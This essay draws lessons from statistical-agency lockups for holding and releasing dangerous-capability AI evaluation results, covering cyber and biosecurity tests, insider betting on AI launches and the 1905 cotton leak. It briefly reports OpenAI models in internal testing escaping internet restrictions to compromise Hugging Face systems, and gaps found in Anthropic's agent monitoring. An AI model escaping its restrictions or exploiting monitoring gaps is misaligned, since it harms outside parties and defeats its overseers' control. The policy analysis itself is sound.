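# Holding, Sharing and Releasing Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Results: Lessons from Statistical Agency Lockups

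## What evaluation results and lockups are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help a person do it. Testers look mostly for skill at cyberattacks and knowledge useful in making biological or chemical weapons. They often know the results weeks before the public does, and someone has to decide who else may see them in the meantime. Government statistical agencies have faced much the same problem for more than a century. They finish a crop forecast or an unemployment rate before anyone outside the agency may see it, and some people would pay a lot to see it sooner. The agencies control access through rules about locked rooms, fixed release times and short lists of readers.

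### One test, and what counts as its result

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government's science department, ran a typical evaluation in 2026. Its staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than one of their earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in, and set OpenAI's models to break into it without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

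*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model a head start. The result still matters, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But someone who hears only "12 out of 12" may conclude that any user of the public model can now break into a real company, which the test did not establish.

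So an evaluation result has to include a judgement as well as a number. The judgement is usually about whether the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own safety policy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

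Scores support the judgement. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in one cyber test set, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The result also includes the method, such as whether the safeguards were on, and the raw logs of what the model did and produced. After a successful cyber test, those logs may contain a working attack.

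### From test run to system card

Developers test their own models, and government bodies called safety institutes test them too. The UK's institute is AISI. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on models that were unreleased at the time, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Independent evaluators such as Irregular, METR and SecureBio work alongside developers and institutes.

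SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, published the dates of one of its assessments in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the unreleased model on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone get past the screening. In the preliminary findings, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for such help when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

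OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new version refused every request with the filters still off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in a backup layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and SecureBio posted its public summary on 2 December.

The interval between obtaining a result and publishing it is called the hold. Counted from the preliminary findings, SecureBio's lasted 33 days.

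On launch day OpenAI also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (whether the model could speed up AI research) and the model's use inside the company, along with a log of changes to the card. A system card can also include outsiders' findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). The developer therefore publishes findings about its own product, including some that others gathered, and no statistical agency is in quite the same position.

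The public sometimes learns of an evaluation result before the model launches. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had reached its preliminary conclusion only the night before. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi reported that the model launched on 3 September, by then rated Critical. OpenAI published its judgement within a day but held the full system card until launch, so one result can have several holds of different lengths.

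Some results concern models with no launch date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models, an account of the review that comes before a model's internal use, and a section on what Anthropic redacts.

### Why statistical agencies guard their figures

Before a statistical agency releases its final figures, its staff know numbers that traders and politicians want. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) produces the US government's crop and livestock reports, and its *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures* says that anyone who saw them early would have an obvious advantage in trading commodities. In 1905, cotton speculators got figures early from inside the Department of Agriculture. The stakes are even higher for monthly jobs figures, which can move markets by trillions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Posted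 Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026).

Politicians also want figures early, because voters judge the government by the unemployment rate. The main US release rule grew out of a political dispute over that rate. In 1971 the Nixon administration was widely criticized for how it described some unemployment figures as they came out. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the first version of its Directive No. 3. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 4* (2008) recounts this history. Because the complaint was about commentary, the rules still cover what officials may say about a figure as well as when they may see it.

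### Lockup, embargo and pre-release access

A lockup is a sealed room where people work on or read unreleased figures and cannot communicate with anyone outside until the release. At NASS, anyone who enters stays until the report is public. Because the room prevents leaks, the agency doesn't have to trust the people inside very much.

An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and not publish it before a set time. Recipients keep their phones and can move freely, so secrecy depends on their promise and on what they would lose by breaking it.

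Pre-release access is permission for named officials to see a result before the public does. The degree of supervision varies. Newsday reported in January 2026 that White House economic officials receive the jobs report on the afternoon before its release and sign agreements to keep the numbers confidential. The Secretary of Agriculture also has pre-release access, but must enter the lockup to learn what a sensitive crop report contains, which makes that access much harder to abuse.

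OMB's Directive No. 4 uses "pre-release access" for any case in which an agency shows a finished product to a person or organisation before releasing it. Its nearest term for a lockup is "secure pre-release access", which means access only inside a secure facility with no way to communicate with the outside.

Figures can get out early under any of these arrangements, through either an early release or a leak. An early release is a mistake by the body itself. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) examines one such incident, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put inflation data on its website 31 minutes early in May 2024. A leak is disclosure before the set time by someone without the authority to make it. Better software may prevent early releases, but it will do little to stop someone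 who has decided to leak figures.

### What the release rules are for

Statistical release rules are meant to ensure that everyone gets the figure at the same moment, that no politician can alter it, and that it is accurate.

NASS's *Security Pledge* commits the agency to equal access. The agency must publish its release dates in advance and give everyone the data at once, so that no person or organisation has an unfair advantage. Before release, only the employees working on a report may see its data.

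The order of events protects the report from political alteration. At NASS, a board of officials who are not political appointees gives the report final approval. The Secretary of Agriculture, or a representative, signs it before being briefed on the details, and the briefing does not change the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* explains that a federal regulation also generally bars staff of a statistical agency's parent department from commenting on the agency's data before the official release.

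The strength of these protections depends partly on policies that an administration can rewrite. In August 2026, Wang reported in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department had removed language banning political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Commerce oversees the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and NIST, which houses CAISI, so the change is relevant to AI testing as well as economic data. OMB's two directives are separate from that policy, and the statistical system's official list, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, still includes both.

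An agency that publishes a figure too soon will have to revise it, but a figure loses value as it ages, and a long hold gives more people more time to disclose it. As a compromise, OMB lets agencies publish preliminary figures as long as they label them, and it warns against "unnecessarily stringent accuracy requirements" that would keep useful information from the public. If the preliminary and final figures differ by a lot, the agency must either improve its early estimates or wait until it has a reliable estimate.

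### What OMB Directives No. 3 and No. 4 require

Directive No. 3 applies to the statistics that OMB designates as principal federal economic indicators. There are currently 36, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Those from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) include gross domestic product, personal income and international trade.

Most of the rules now in force come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Agencies should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. They must announce the date and time of each release for the coming year and keep to one or two fixed times of day. The agency must physically secure the public copies once staff have prepared them. Nobody outside the agency may see the figures early except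 under stated conditions, which are strict for most people and looser for the President.

Other provisions concern long-term trust. An agency that plans to change how it calculates a monthly or quarterly figure must announce the change at least three reports ahead. Every three years it must send OMB an evaluation of each indicator, covering the size and direction of revisions and how well the agency prevented early disclosure. Executive branch employees, other than the agency's own technical experts, must also wait after a release before commenting publicly. The 1985 text set the wait at one hour, and OMB cut it to 30 minutes in a revision listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 15, 2024* (2024).

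Directive No. 4 extends similar principles to the statistical agencies' other products. The agency alone decides when to publish. Its press release must describe the data without policy pronouncements, which officials may make separately and in their own name. An agency may share a product early only when it considers the product final, meaning that it meets the agency's quality standards and needs no further changes. If someone breaks an embargo, the agency must publish immediately so that people with early access do not keep their advantage. If an agency discovers an error after publication, it must alert users as quickly as possible and explain the correction.

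The head of an agency may waive equal access when particular people need information, on health or safety for instance, so urgently that the normal procedure would delay it unduly. The agency must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. A cyber result that defenders need before attackers learn of it looks much like the case OMB had in mind.

Other parts of the directives fit AI testing less well. SecureBio's preliminary findings led OpenAI to change the model, whereas a crop forecast does not change the crop. If SecureBio had followed the rule that only final products may be shared early, OpenAI would not have learned of the refusal problem until 13 November, four days before launch. Equal access also works only if a figure is harmless once everyone has it, and nobody can assume that of logs containing a working attack. The statistical rules therefore need sorting by whether each helps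 to decide who should see a dangerous-capability result, when, and under what conditions.

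## Deciding what to protect, from whom and for how long

A crop forecast needs protection mainly from traders, and only until its release. An evaluation result that gets out early can do harm in at least five ways. Each harm would come from different people, and a precaution against one can make another worse.

### The harms of early disclosure

Trading is the harm that statistical agencies know best. Anyone on the access list (the named people allowed to see a result during the hold) could bet on what they have read, or pass it to a friend who will. For AI results, those people are the developer's employees, outside testers and officials at a safety institute. Share prices respond to this sort of news, as they did when a draft about Anthropic's Mythos model got out early. Whoever takes the other side of the trade loses money. Less obviously, a tester who has bet that a developer will rate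 its model "Critical" now has a financial interest in that rating.

Attackers could use the technical detail. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Some of his categories fit evaluation results closely. A data hazard is a specific dangerous piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working cyber exploit would also count. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such detail, because a capable person who learns that something is possible can sometimes work out how to do it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one potent option among many already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

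So even a one-line judgement that a model can help a novice make a known weapon reveals some information. But Bostrom set out only to catalogue harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling a result an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

Detailed logs and methods can reveal commercial secrets that would benefit competitors, such as how a company trains, equips and restricts its models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's can expose valuable material, including the environments in which a developer trains its models.

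Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer can train on leaked questions and raise its model's scores without making the model safer. Partly for this reason, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) kept the test prompts private in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measures how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

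Yet rivals are sometimes the right people to tell. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed to share information, including about "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

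People entitled to see a result can also do harm by pressing the evaluator to change it. An executive may have a launch date to meet, or an official may have a policy to defend. A short access list does little to prevent this, because these people are usually on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control of their public reports. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make the developer look bad, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

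A false alarm may start without bad intent, when someone repeats a preliminary number and the public takes it for the final one. If SecureBio's early finding on GPT-6.2 Astra had leaked in October, readers might have taken a gap in a backup safeguard to mean that the model would help almost anyone.

Because of this risk, Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each AI system but withheld its scores on particular hazards. They could not yet give those scores a meaningful margin of error. Their automated judge made more mistakes than they wanted, and they had only 24 starting prompts for each type of hazard. Deadlines can make the problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an incident-reporting timeline that leaves no time for analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports.

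The risk of a false alarm is a reason to delay releasing results, but trading and political pressure are reasons to release them quickly. Some technical detail may be too dangerous to publish at all.

### Five parts of a result

A single hold period for a whole evaluation result would be too long for most of its parts or too short for the most dangerous ones. It is better to set a separate hold for the fact that a test took place, the judgement on whether the model crossed a threshold, the scores, the method, and the raw transcripts with any working exploits.

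The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly divides information from biological evaluations by audience. The public gets the research question, a general account of the method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, can also see the detailed method and the full threat models, which describe who might attack and how. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets go only to people who need them to act.

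The tiers mostly specify who may see information and rarely specify when. The exception is vulnerabilities, which evaluators may share more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a preset time, such as 12 months. The rough scheme below extends this approach to cyber results and to the weeks before publication.

| Part of the result | Main harm if it gets out early | Audience during the hold | Length of hold |
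|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Bets on the launch date; rivals learn of an unannounced model | The developer, the testers and any safety institute involved | Until the developer announces the model, or until a fixed date if it has no launch planned |
| The judgement against a threshold | Trading; pressure to alter it; false alarm if it is provisional | Those who decide on launch and safeguards, the safety institute, and anyone who must act at once | Days or weeks, until reviewers have checked it, and no later than launch |
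| The scores | False alarm or false comfort, especially without margins of error; trading | The same people, plus outside reviewers | Overall scores: as for the judgement. Breakdowns that reveal a weak point: until the developer has dealt with it |
| The method | Misuse of techniques that draw out dangerous abilities; loss of commercial secrets; training on the test | Other evaluators and developers, with limits on use | General account: until launch. Sensitive details: open-ended, with regular review |
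| Raw transcripts and working exploits | Misuse by attackers | The testers, whoever can fix the flaw, and authorised auditors | Exploits: until there is a fix, with a preset date for review. Weapons instructions: indefinitely |

Even the fact that a test took place may need protection, because it could be the easiest part of an evaluation to bet on. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before OpenAI launched it. Anyone who learned of that access on the day it began could have guessed that a release was near.

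Another reason the judgement is hard to contain is that it fits in a text message. A short hold is therefore safer than an elaborate one. OpenAI left little time for a leak by announcing its preliminary "Critical" judgement within a day.

How much protection scores need depends largely on how finely the evaluator breaks them down and who could use the breakdown. Before deciding what to release, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be in each category. They also asked whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers were short of information or of materials.

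They expect never to publish results on indiscriminate weapons in more detail than results pooled across all the systems tested. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised them that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They now expect to publish those results once they can give margins of error.

Auditors need access to the raw records to check the published claims. Maple and colleagues keep the prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised reviewers to examine under controlled conditions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing internal results with outside evaluators helps them verify a company's safety claims but also increases the security risk.

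### Where AI results differ from statistics

When an embargo is broken, OMB's remedy is to publish immediately, which works because a crop figure is harmless once everyone has it. The remedy doesn't work for a dangerous method such as an exploit, which is still dangerous after publication. Publishing it because a few people had already seen it would give it to everyone else.

Maple and colleagues similarly treated every release as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. They judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically do rather than the harm they thought most likely.

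The danger sometimes passes. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix a flaw for all users, which makes the transcript that exposed it much less useful to an attacker. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, nobody can fix every copy. Instructions for making a pathogen also remain dangerous. A release calendar like those statistical agencies use can therefore work for judgements and overall scores, but how long to withhold an exploit has to depend on whether it still works.

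A severe finding may also need action before any release date. A crop forecast doesn't require anyone to make repairs, but if a test uncovers a flaw that attackers could already be using, whoever can fix it needs to know that day, even if the system card is weeks away. The Frontier Model Forum lets those to whom a vulnerability matters, including national security agencies, learn of it privately. Developers therefore need a procedure for urgent findings alongside the release date.

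Another difference is that a company may be using a model internally while it holds the model's evaluation results. In 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got round restrictions on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the model involved. The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company, who have no way of knowing what its tests have found.

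If evaluation results are held until launch, results for a model that stays inside the company might never be published. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, which would give those results a release date that doesn't depend on a launch.

An earlier assessment shows why the parts need separate treatment. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The public had good reason to learn that the monitoring had gaps, but did not need to know exactly where they were until Anthropic had closed them.

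### What early knowledge is worth

Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as product launches, give some idea of what early knowledge about AI companies is worth. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on one site, Polymarket, bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. That isn't much money, and the bettors may have just guessed well.

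OpenAI did find an insider in another case. The executive Fidji Simo told staff in a 2026 message that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". WIRED revealed the message in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so nothing connects this case to the GPT-5.2 bets.

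The same report describes a search by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, for suspicious bets on OpenAI since March 2023. The platform flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on factors such as account age and bet size. Most concerned launch dates, but the owner of one new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in 2023.

The most striking cluster of bets came before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that 13 wallets opened within 40 hours of the announcement and together bet $309,486 on the launch date. This was probably not luck, but it could have been 13 insiders, one insider with 13 wallets, or people acting on a rumour that had spread well beyond the company.

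In the largest case, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used confidential data from an internal Google tool to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The data came from "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches.

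According to the complaint, the tool displayed "Google Confidential" in red, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies. But a Google spokesperson said the tool was "available to all employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A Google engineer is facing federal charges*). If the allegations are true, the warnings did not stop him, and a short access list might have worked better.

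The bettors in these cases apparently traded on launch dates, a chief executive's job and search rankings. Nobody has reported that any of the cases involved evaluation results. But a bad result can delay a launch, so someone who knows the result may be able to profit by betting on the launch date, even if there is no market on the test itself. A large bet can also leak information, because other people see the odds move. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has described this as an attraction, telling Axios that the site creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

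The law may offer little protection. On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The lawyers argue that his bets were not financial instruments under US commodities law, that the US has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google.

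The argument about commercial value matters most for evaluation results. In 2025 a US appeals court threw out the conviction of a former executive of OpenSea, a digital art marketplace. The law firm Sidley, in *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, explains that the court treated confidential business information as property under the wire fraud law only if it had independent economic value to the business. A developer could probably show that a launch date has such value. It would be harder to show for a failed biology test, and harder still if the result belonged to a government institute. Prosecutors could charge commodities fraud, which doesn't require the information to be property, but they would have to persuade the court that the bet falls under commodities law.

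Employers can act before the courts settle this, and The Information reports that more of them are extending their insider trading bans to cover prediction markets.

### How much to publish after the hold

Once the hold ends, the developer still has to decide how much to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue for more detail in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and propose a standard for providing it. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, in which a model is given a fixed set of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat the test is relevant to, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's best performance, how the model performed, how humans or another baseline performed, and how the evaluators interpreted the results.

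Some criteria are simple, such as stating the number of questions. Others would tell readers much more about the judgement. For example, a report should say which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before the test. It should also say how long they had to interpret the results before deployment and whether they disagreed. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The points measure only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can score well if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

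McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need this detail to avoid both too much caution and too little. Testing is a young field and evaluators often work under intense time pressure, so mistakes are likely, and more readers would catch more of them. Other companies that reported on the safety of their own products have also hidden problems. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

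*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Even so, the comparison shows how much a missing detail can matter.

OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had apparently reached their ceiling, so a reader of the original report would have seen no progress in a dangerous skill when there had been some.

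Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the humans took a harder version of one test, but readers can learn far more about the risk from it than from a comparison with earlier models.

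The case for withholding details is that publication is permanent and they could help an attacker. The most contentious details are the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the details within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want them public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours evaluators spent, or general principles such as the use of tools.

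The Forum also says that researchers may choose to publish less if a model crosses a danger threshold, perhaps little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want developers to be most open when they claim that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check that claim. This is partly sensible, since evidence that a model can't do something is of little use to attackers. But this approach would leave the public knowing least about the most dangerous models.

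Suddenly publishing less can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. If a developer usually publishes 20 pages on biology and then publishes two, readers may infer that it found something dangerous. The developer could avoid this by deciding the form of the report before it knows the result, much as statistical agencies set their release dates in advance.

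The two sides disagree less than they seem to. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined missed the same seven STREAM criteria. Most notably, they lacked example questions, full details of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and the conditions under which the developer would admit that its conclusion was wrong. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends publishing an example question with any hazardous details removed, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use a statement of what would change the developer's mind. Of these omissions, only the elicitation details have a strong safety reason behind them. The case for publishing is stronger for the judgement, the overall scores and most of the method.

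For details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent party, such as a safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The developer then loses no credit under STREAM for omitting the details. But the public has to trust the reviewer, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for access to its next model may hesitate to be harsh. Each reviewer also adds people to the access list, so developers should choose reviewers before testing begins and keep their number small.

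## Holding results in a closed group: the crop report lockup

Results can leak even when very few people have access to them. In 1905, one of the three US Department of Agriculture (USDA) officials who set the government's cotton figures was passing them to a trader. The department responded by locking its statisticians in until the report was out, and still does so for its most sensitive crop reports.

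### The 1905 cotton leak

USDA's Bureau of Statistics, a forerunner of NASS, was already taking some precautions, according to the farm newspaper AgriNews's summary of a history by Rich Allen of NASS. The bureau tabulated each source of information separately and combined the sources only shortly before a release. Three officials, led by the bureau chief, John Hyde, then compared the results with earlier months and years and chose the figures to publish. On cotton report days, the bureau telegraphed the report across the country at noon, and the commodity markets stopped trading from noon until one.

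The weak point was the time between the decision and the telegram. Once the three officials had set the figures, they could leave the building. One of them, the assistant statistician Edwin Holmes, met the New York cotton trader Louis Van Riper and told him the coming estimate. Van Riper then traded on it.

By 1904 there were rumours of insider trading. Hyde didn't believe them, but he ordered all three officials to stay in the work area until the report was out, to show that the system was sound. Holmes and Van Riper switched to signalling with a window blind. They apparently guessed a likely national figure in advance. Holmes raised the blind to the middle of the window if the real total was close to that figure, and moved it according to an agreed scale if the total was higher or lower. This could convey only a rough number, but that is enough for a trader to tell whether the report will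 surprise the market.

A revision to the cotton acreage figures accidentally exposed the scheme. On 2 June 1905 the officials settled the figures and Holmes sent his signal. Then someone else who had worked on the report asked them to reconsider, and they changed the figures. Van Riper, who had already traded on the old ones, sent a telegram complaining that the published report was "fraudulent". In explaining why, he revealed that he had known the original figures in advance.

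Six weeks later, Secretary of Agriculture James Wilson called Holmes a "scoundrel" and discussed whether to remove Hyde, according to the catalogue summary of *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905). By the end of August, a grand jury had indicted Holmes, as the Auckland Star's *AMERICAN COTTON JUGGLE* (1905) reported from New York.

The case against the speculators took much longer. According to Hough (1908), the federal judge in *United States v. Haas*, prosecutors alleged that Holmes had agreed to give Moses Haas and others advance information and to get a false cotton report published, in return for a percentage of whatever they made by speculating. The ruling gives no figure for the profits. The alleged plan to publish a false report involves the same conflict of interest as a tester's bet on a model's rating.

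Haas argued that the United States had lost nothing of value and that Holmes had broken no statute, only a department rule against releasing crop information without a bureau chief's written approval. Hough rejected both arguments. Depriving the government of proper service was enough for a charge of conspiracy to defraud it. The law also made it a crime to induce someone acting for the government to violate a "lawful duty", which included obeying a department rule known to that person. Hough assumed for the sake of argument that Holmes had committed no crime by leaking.

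He decided only whether the indictments described crimes, and the litigation continued. It reached the Supreme Court in February 1910, nearly five years after the leak, as *Haas v. Henkel* (1910). OpenJurist's *Opinions Mentioning Statistical Bureau* lists a parallel case brought by Theodore Price, a well-known broker who had denied any part in the leak.

USDA moved faster than the courts, creating a Crop Reporting Board in 1905, which NASS now calls the Agricultural Statistics Board. In the board's early decades, the clerks who added up returns for heavily traded crops did not know which states the numbers came from, so they could not work out a total. According to Time's *husbandry crops this month*, crop reports arrived in specially marked and coloured envelopes, the Secretary of Agriculture kept them in a safe, and they went to the board under police guard on the day of the estimate.

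Everyone who works for NASS signs a confidentiality certification each year, and NASS warns that an offender now faces up to five years in jail, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

### Inside the modern lockup

For a crop report, NASS field offices in the states gather survey answers and field measurements, encrypt their estimates for the market-sensitive crops and send them to headquarters. The estimates stay encrypted until staff have secured the lockup area, so nobody at headquarters can work out the national figure early, and anyone who broke into the computers would find only encrypted files. People in a field office know their own state's estimate, which could be valuable if the state grows a lot of corn, but they don't have other states' estimates.

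Staff then seal the area. Roger Bernard of *Farm Journal* watched them do it in 2007, and his *Under Lock And Key* reports that the lockup began at around midnight for an 8:30 a.m. release. NASS has since moved the release to noon, the hour of the old cotton reports, and its *USDA unlocks the power of producer insights* (2026) gave that time for the August 2026 report.

An officer stands at the only open entrance, and the other doors have locks and alarms. This keeps out anyone who isn't working on the report. Bernard reported that even the head of NASS did not see the data before release.

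Staff pull opaque shades over the windows and fix them shut with tamper-resistant seals, which prevents signals like Holmes's. The shades also help block wireless signals. In 2007 they had bars to stop anyone pulling them out of their tracks, and only the person who had sealed a shade could reopen it.

Everyone hands over phones and other wireless devices before going in, so nobody can text a number to a friend or photograph a page. People also sign a form confirming that they have brought no device in. A farmer who visited in August 2024 told AgriNews that he put his phone in a locker, walked through a metal detector and entered through a double set of doors.

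Phone and internet connections inside the lockup are off. Otherwise, someone could send the figure from an office computer, or an outside hacker could reach the files once staff had decrypted them. Equipment also monitors the area for wireless transmissions in case someone has brought in a device. In 2007, staff confiscated any devices they found.

Each board member studies the same information alone before recommending a figure. The chair then leads a discussion until the board agrees on a national figure, for which the sample is largest, and career statisticians adjust the state figures to fit it. This procedure is mainly a way to get the number right, but it also makes it harder for one person to produce a false report of the kind that prosecutors accused Holmes of arranging.

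Nobody may leave before the release, because Holmes originally leaked information by walking out and talking. Someone can leave in an emergency, but an armed guard stays with them until the report is public. Jim Brueggen of NASS told Bernard that the data, while important, "is not worth one life", and the newer locks are electronic so that people can break out to save one.

The Secretary of Agriculture comes in last, to sign the report and then hear its contents. In 2007 this happened at 8 a.m., half an hour before publication, which left little time to change the report or use it. The signature alone is not much of a safeguard, since an 1892 law already required the Secretary to approve crop reports before publication, and that did not stop Holmes. Approval is still part of the procedure, and the Deputy Secretary approved the February issue of NASS's *Crop Production* (2026) on February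 10.

NASS admits guests only in the last hour, to watch the final stage, and they cannot leave early. Reporters had a similar arrangement until NASS ended it in 2018.

Bernard noted that rumours of leaks to the market continued despite all this security. Nobody can disprove such rumours completely. But apart from its physical security, the lockup limits the opportunity for leaks because the national figure exists for only a few hours before publication, and nobody outside knows it during that time.

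### The Australian leak of 2013 and 2014

At the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), some staff knew market-sensitive figures days before their release and worked in ordinary offices, where they had their phones. In 2013 one of them, Christopher Hill, agreed to send unpublished figures to Lukas Kamay, a university friend who worked at National Australia Bank.

The *2014–15 Annual Report* of Australia's federal prosecutor, the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP), describes the method. Hill opened figures on employment, retail trade, building approvals and private expenditure, which his job entitled him to see. He copied them by hand, took his notes out of the building and passed the main numbers to Kamay by mobile phone. Kamay used them to trade derivatives tied to the Australian dollar.

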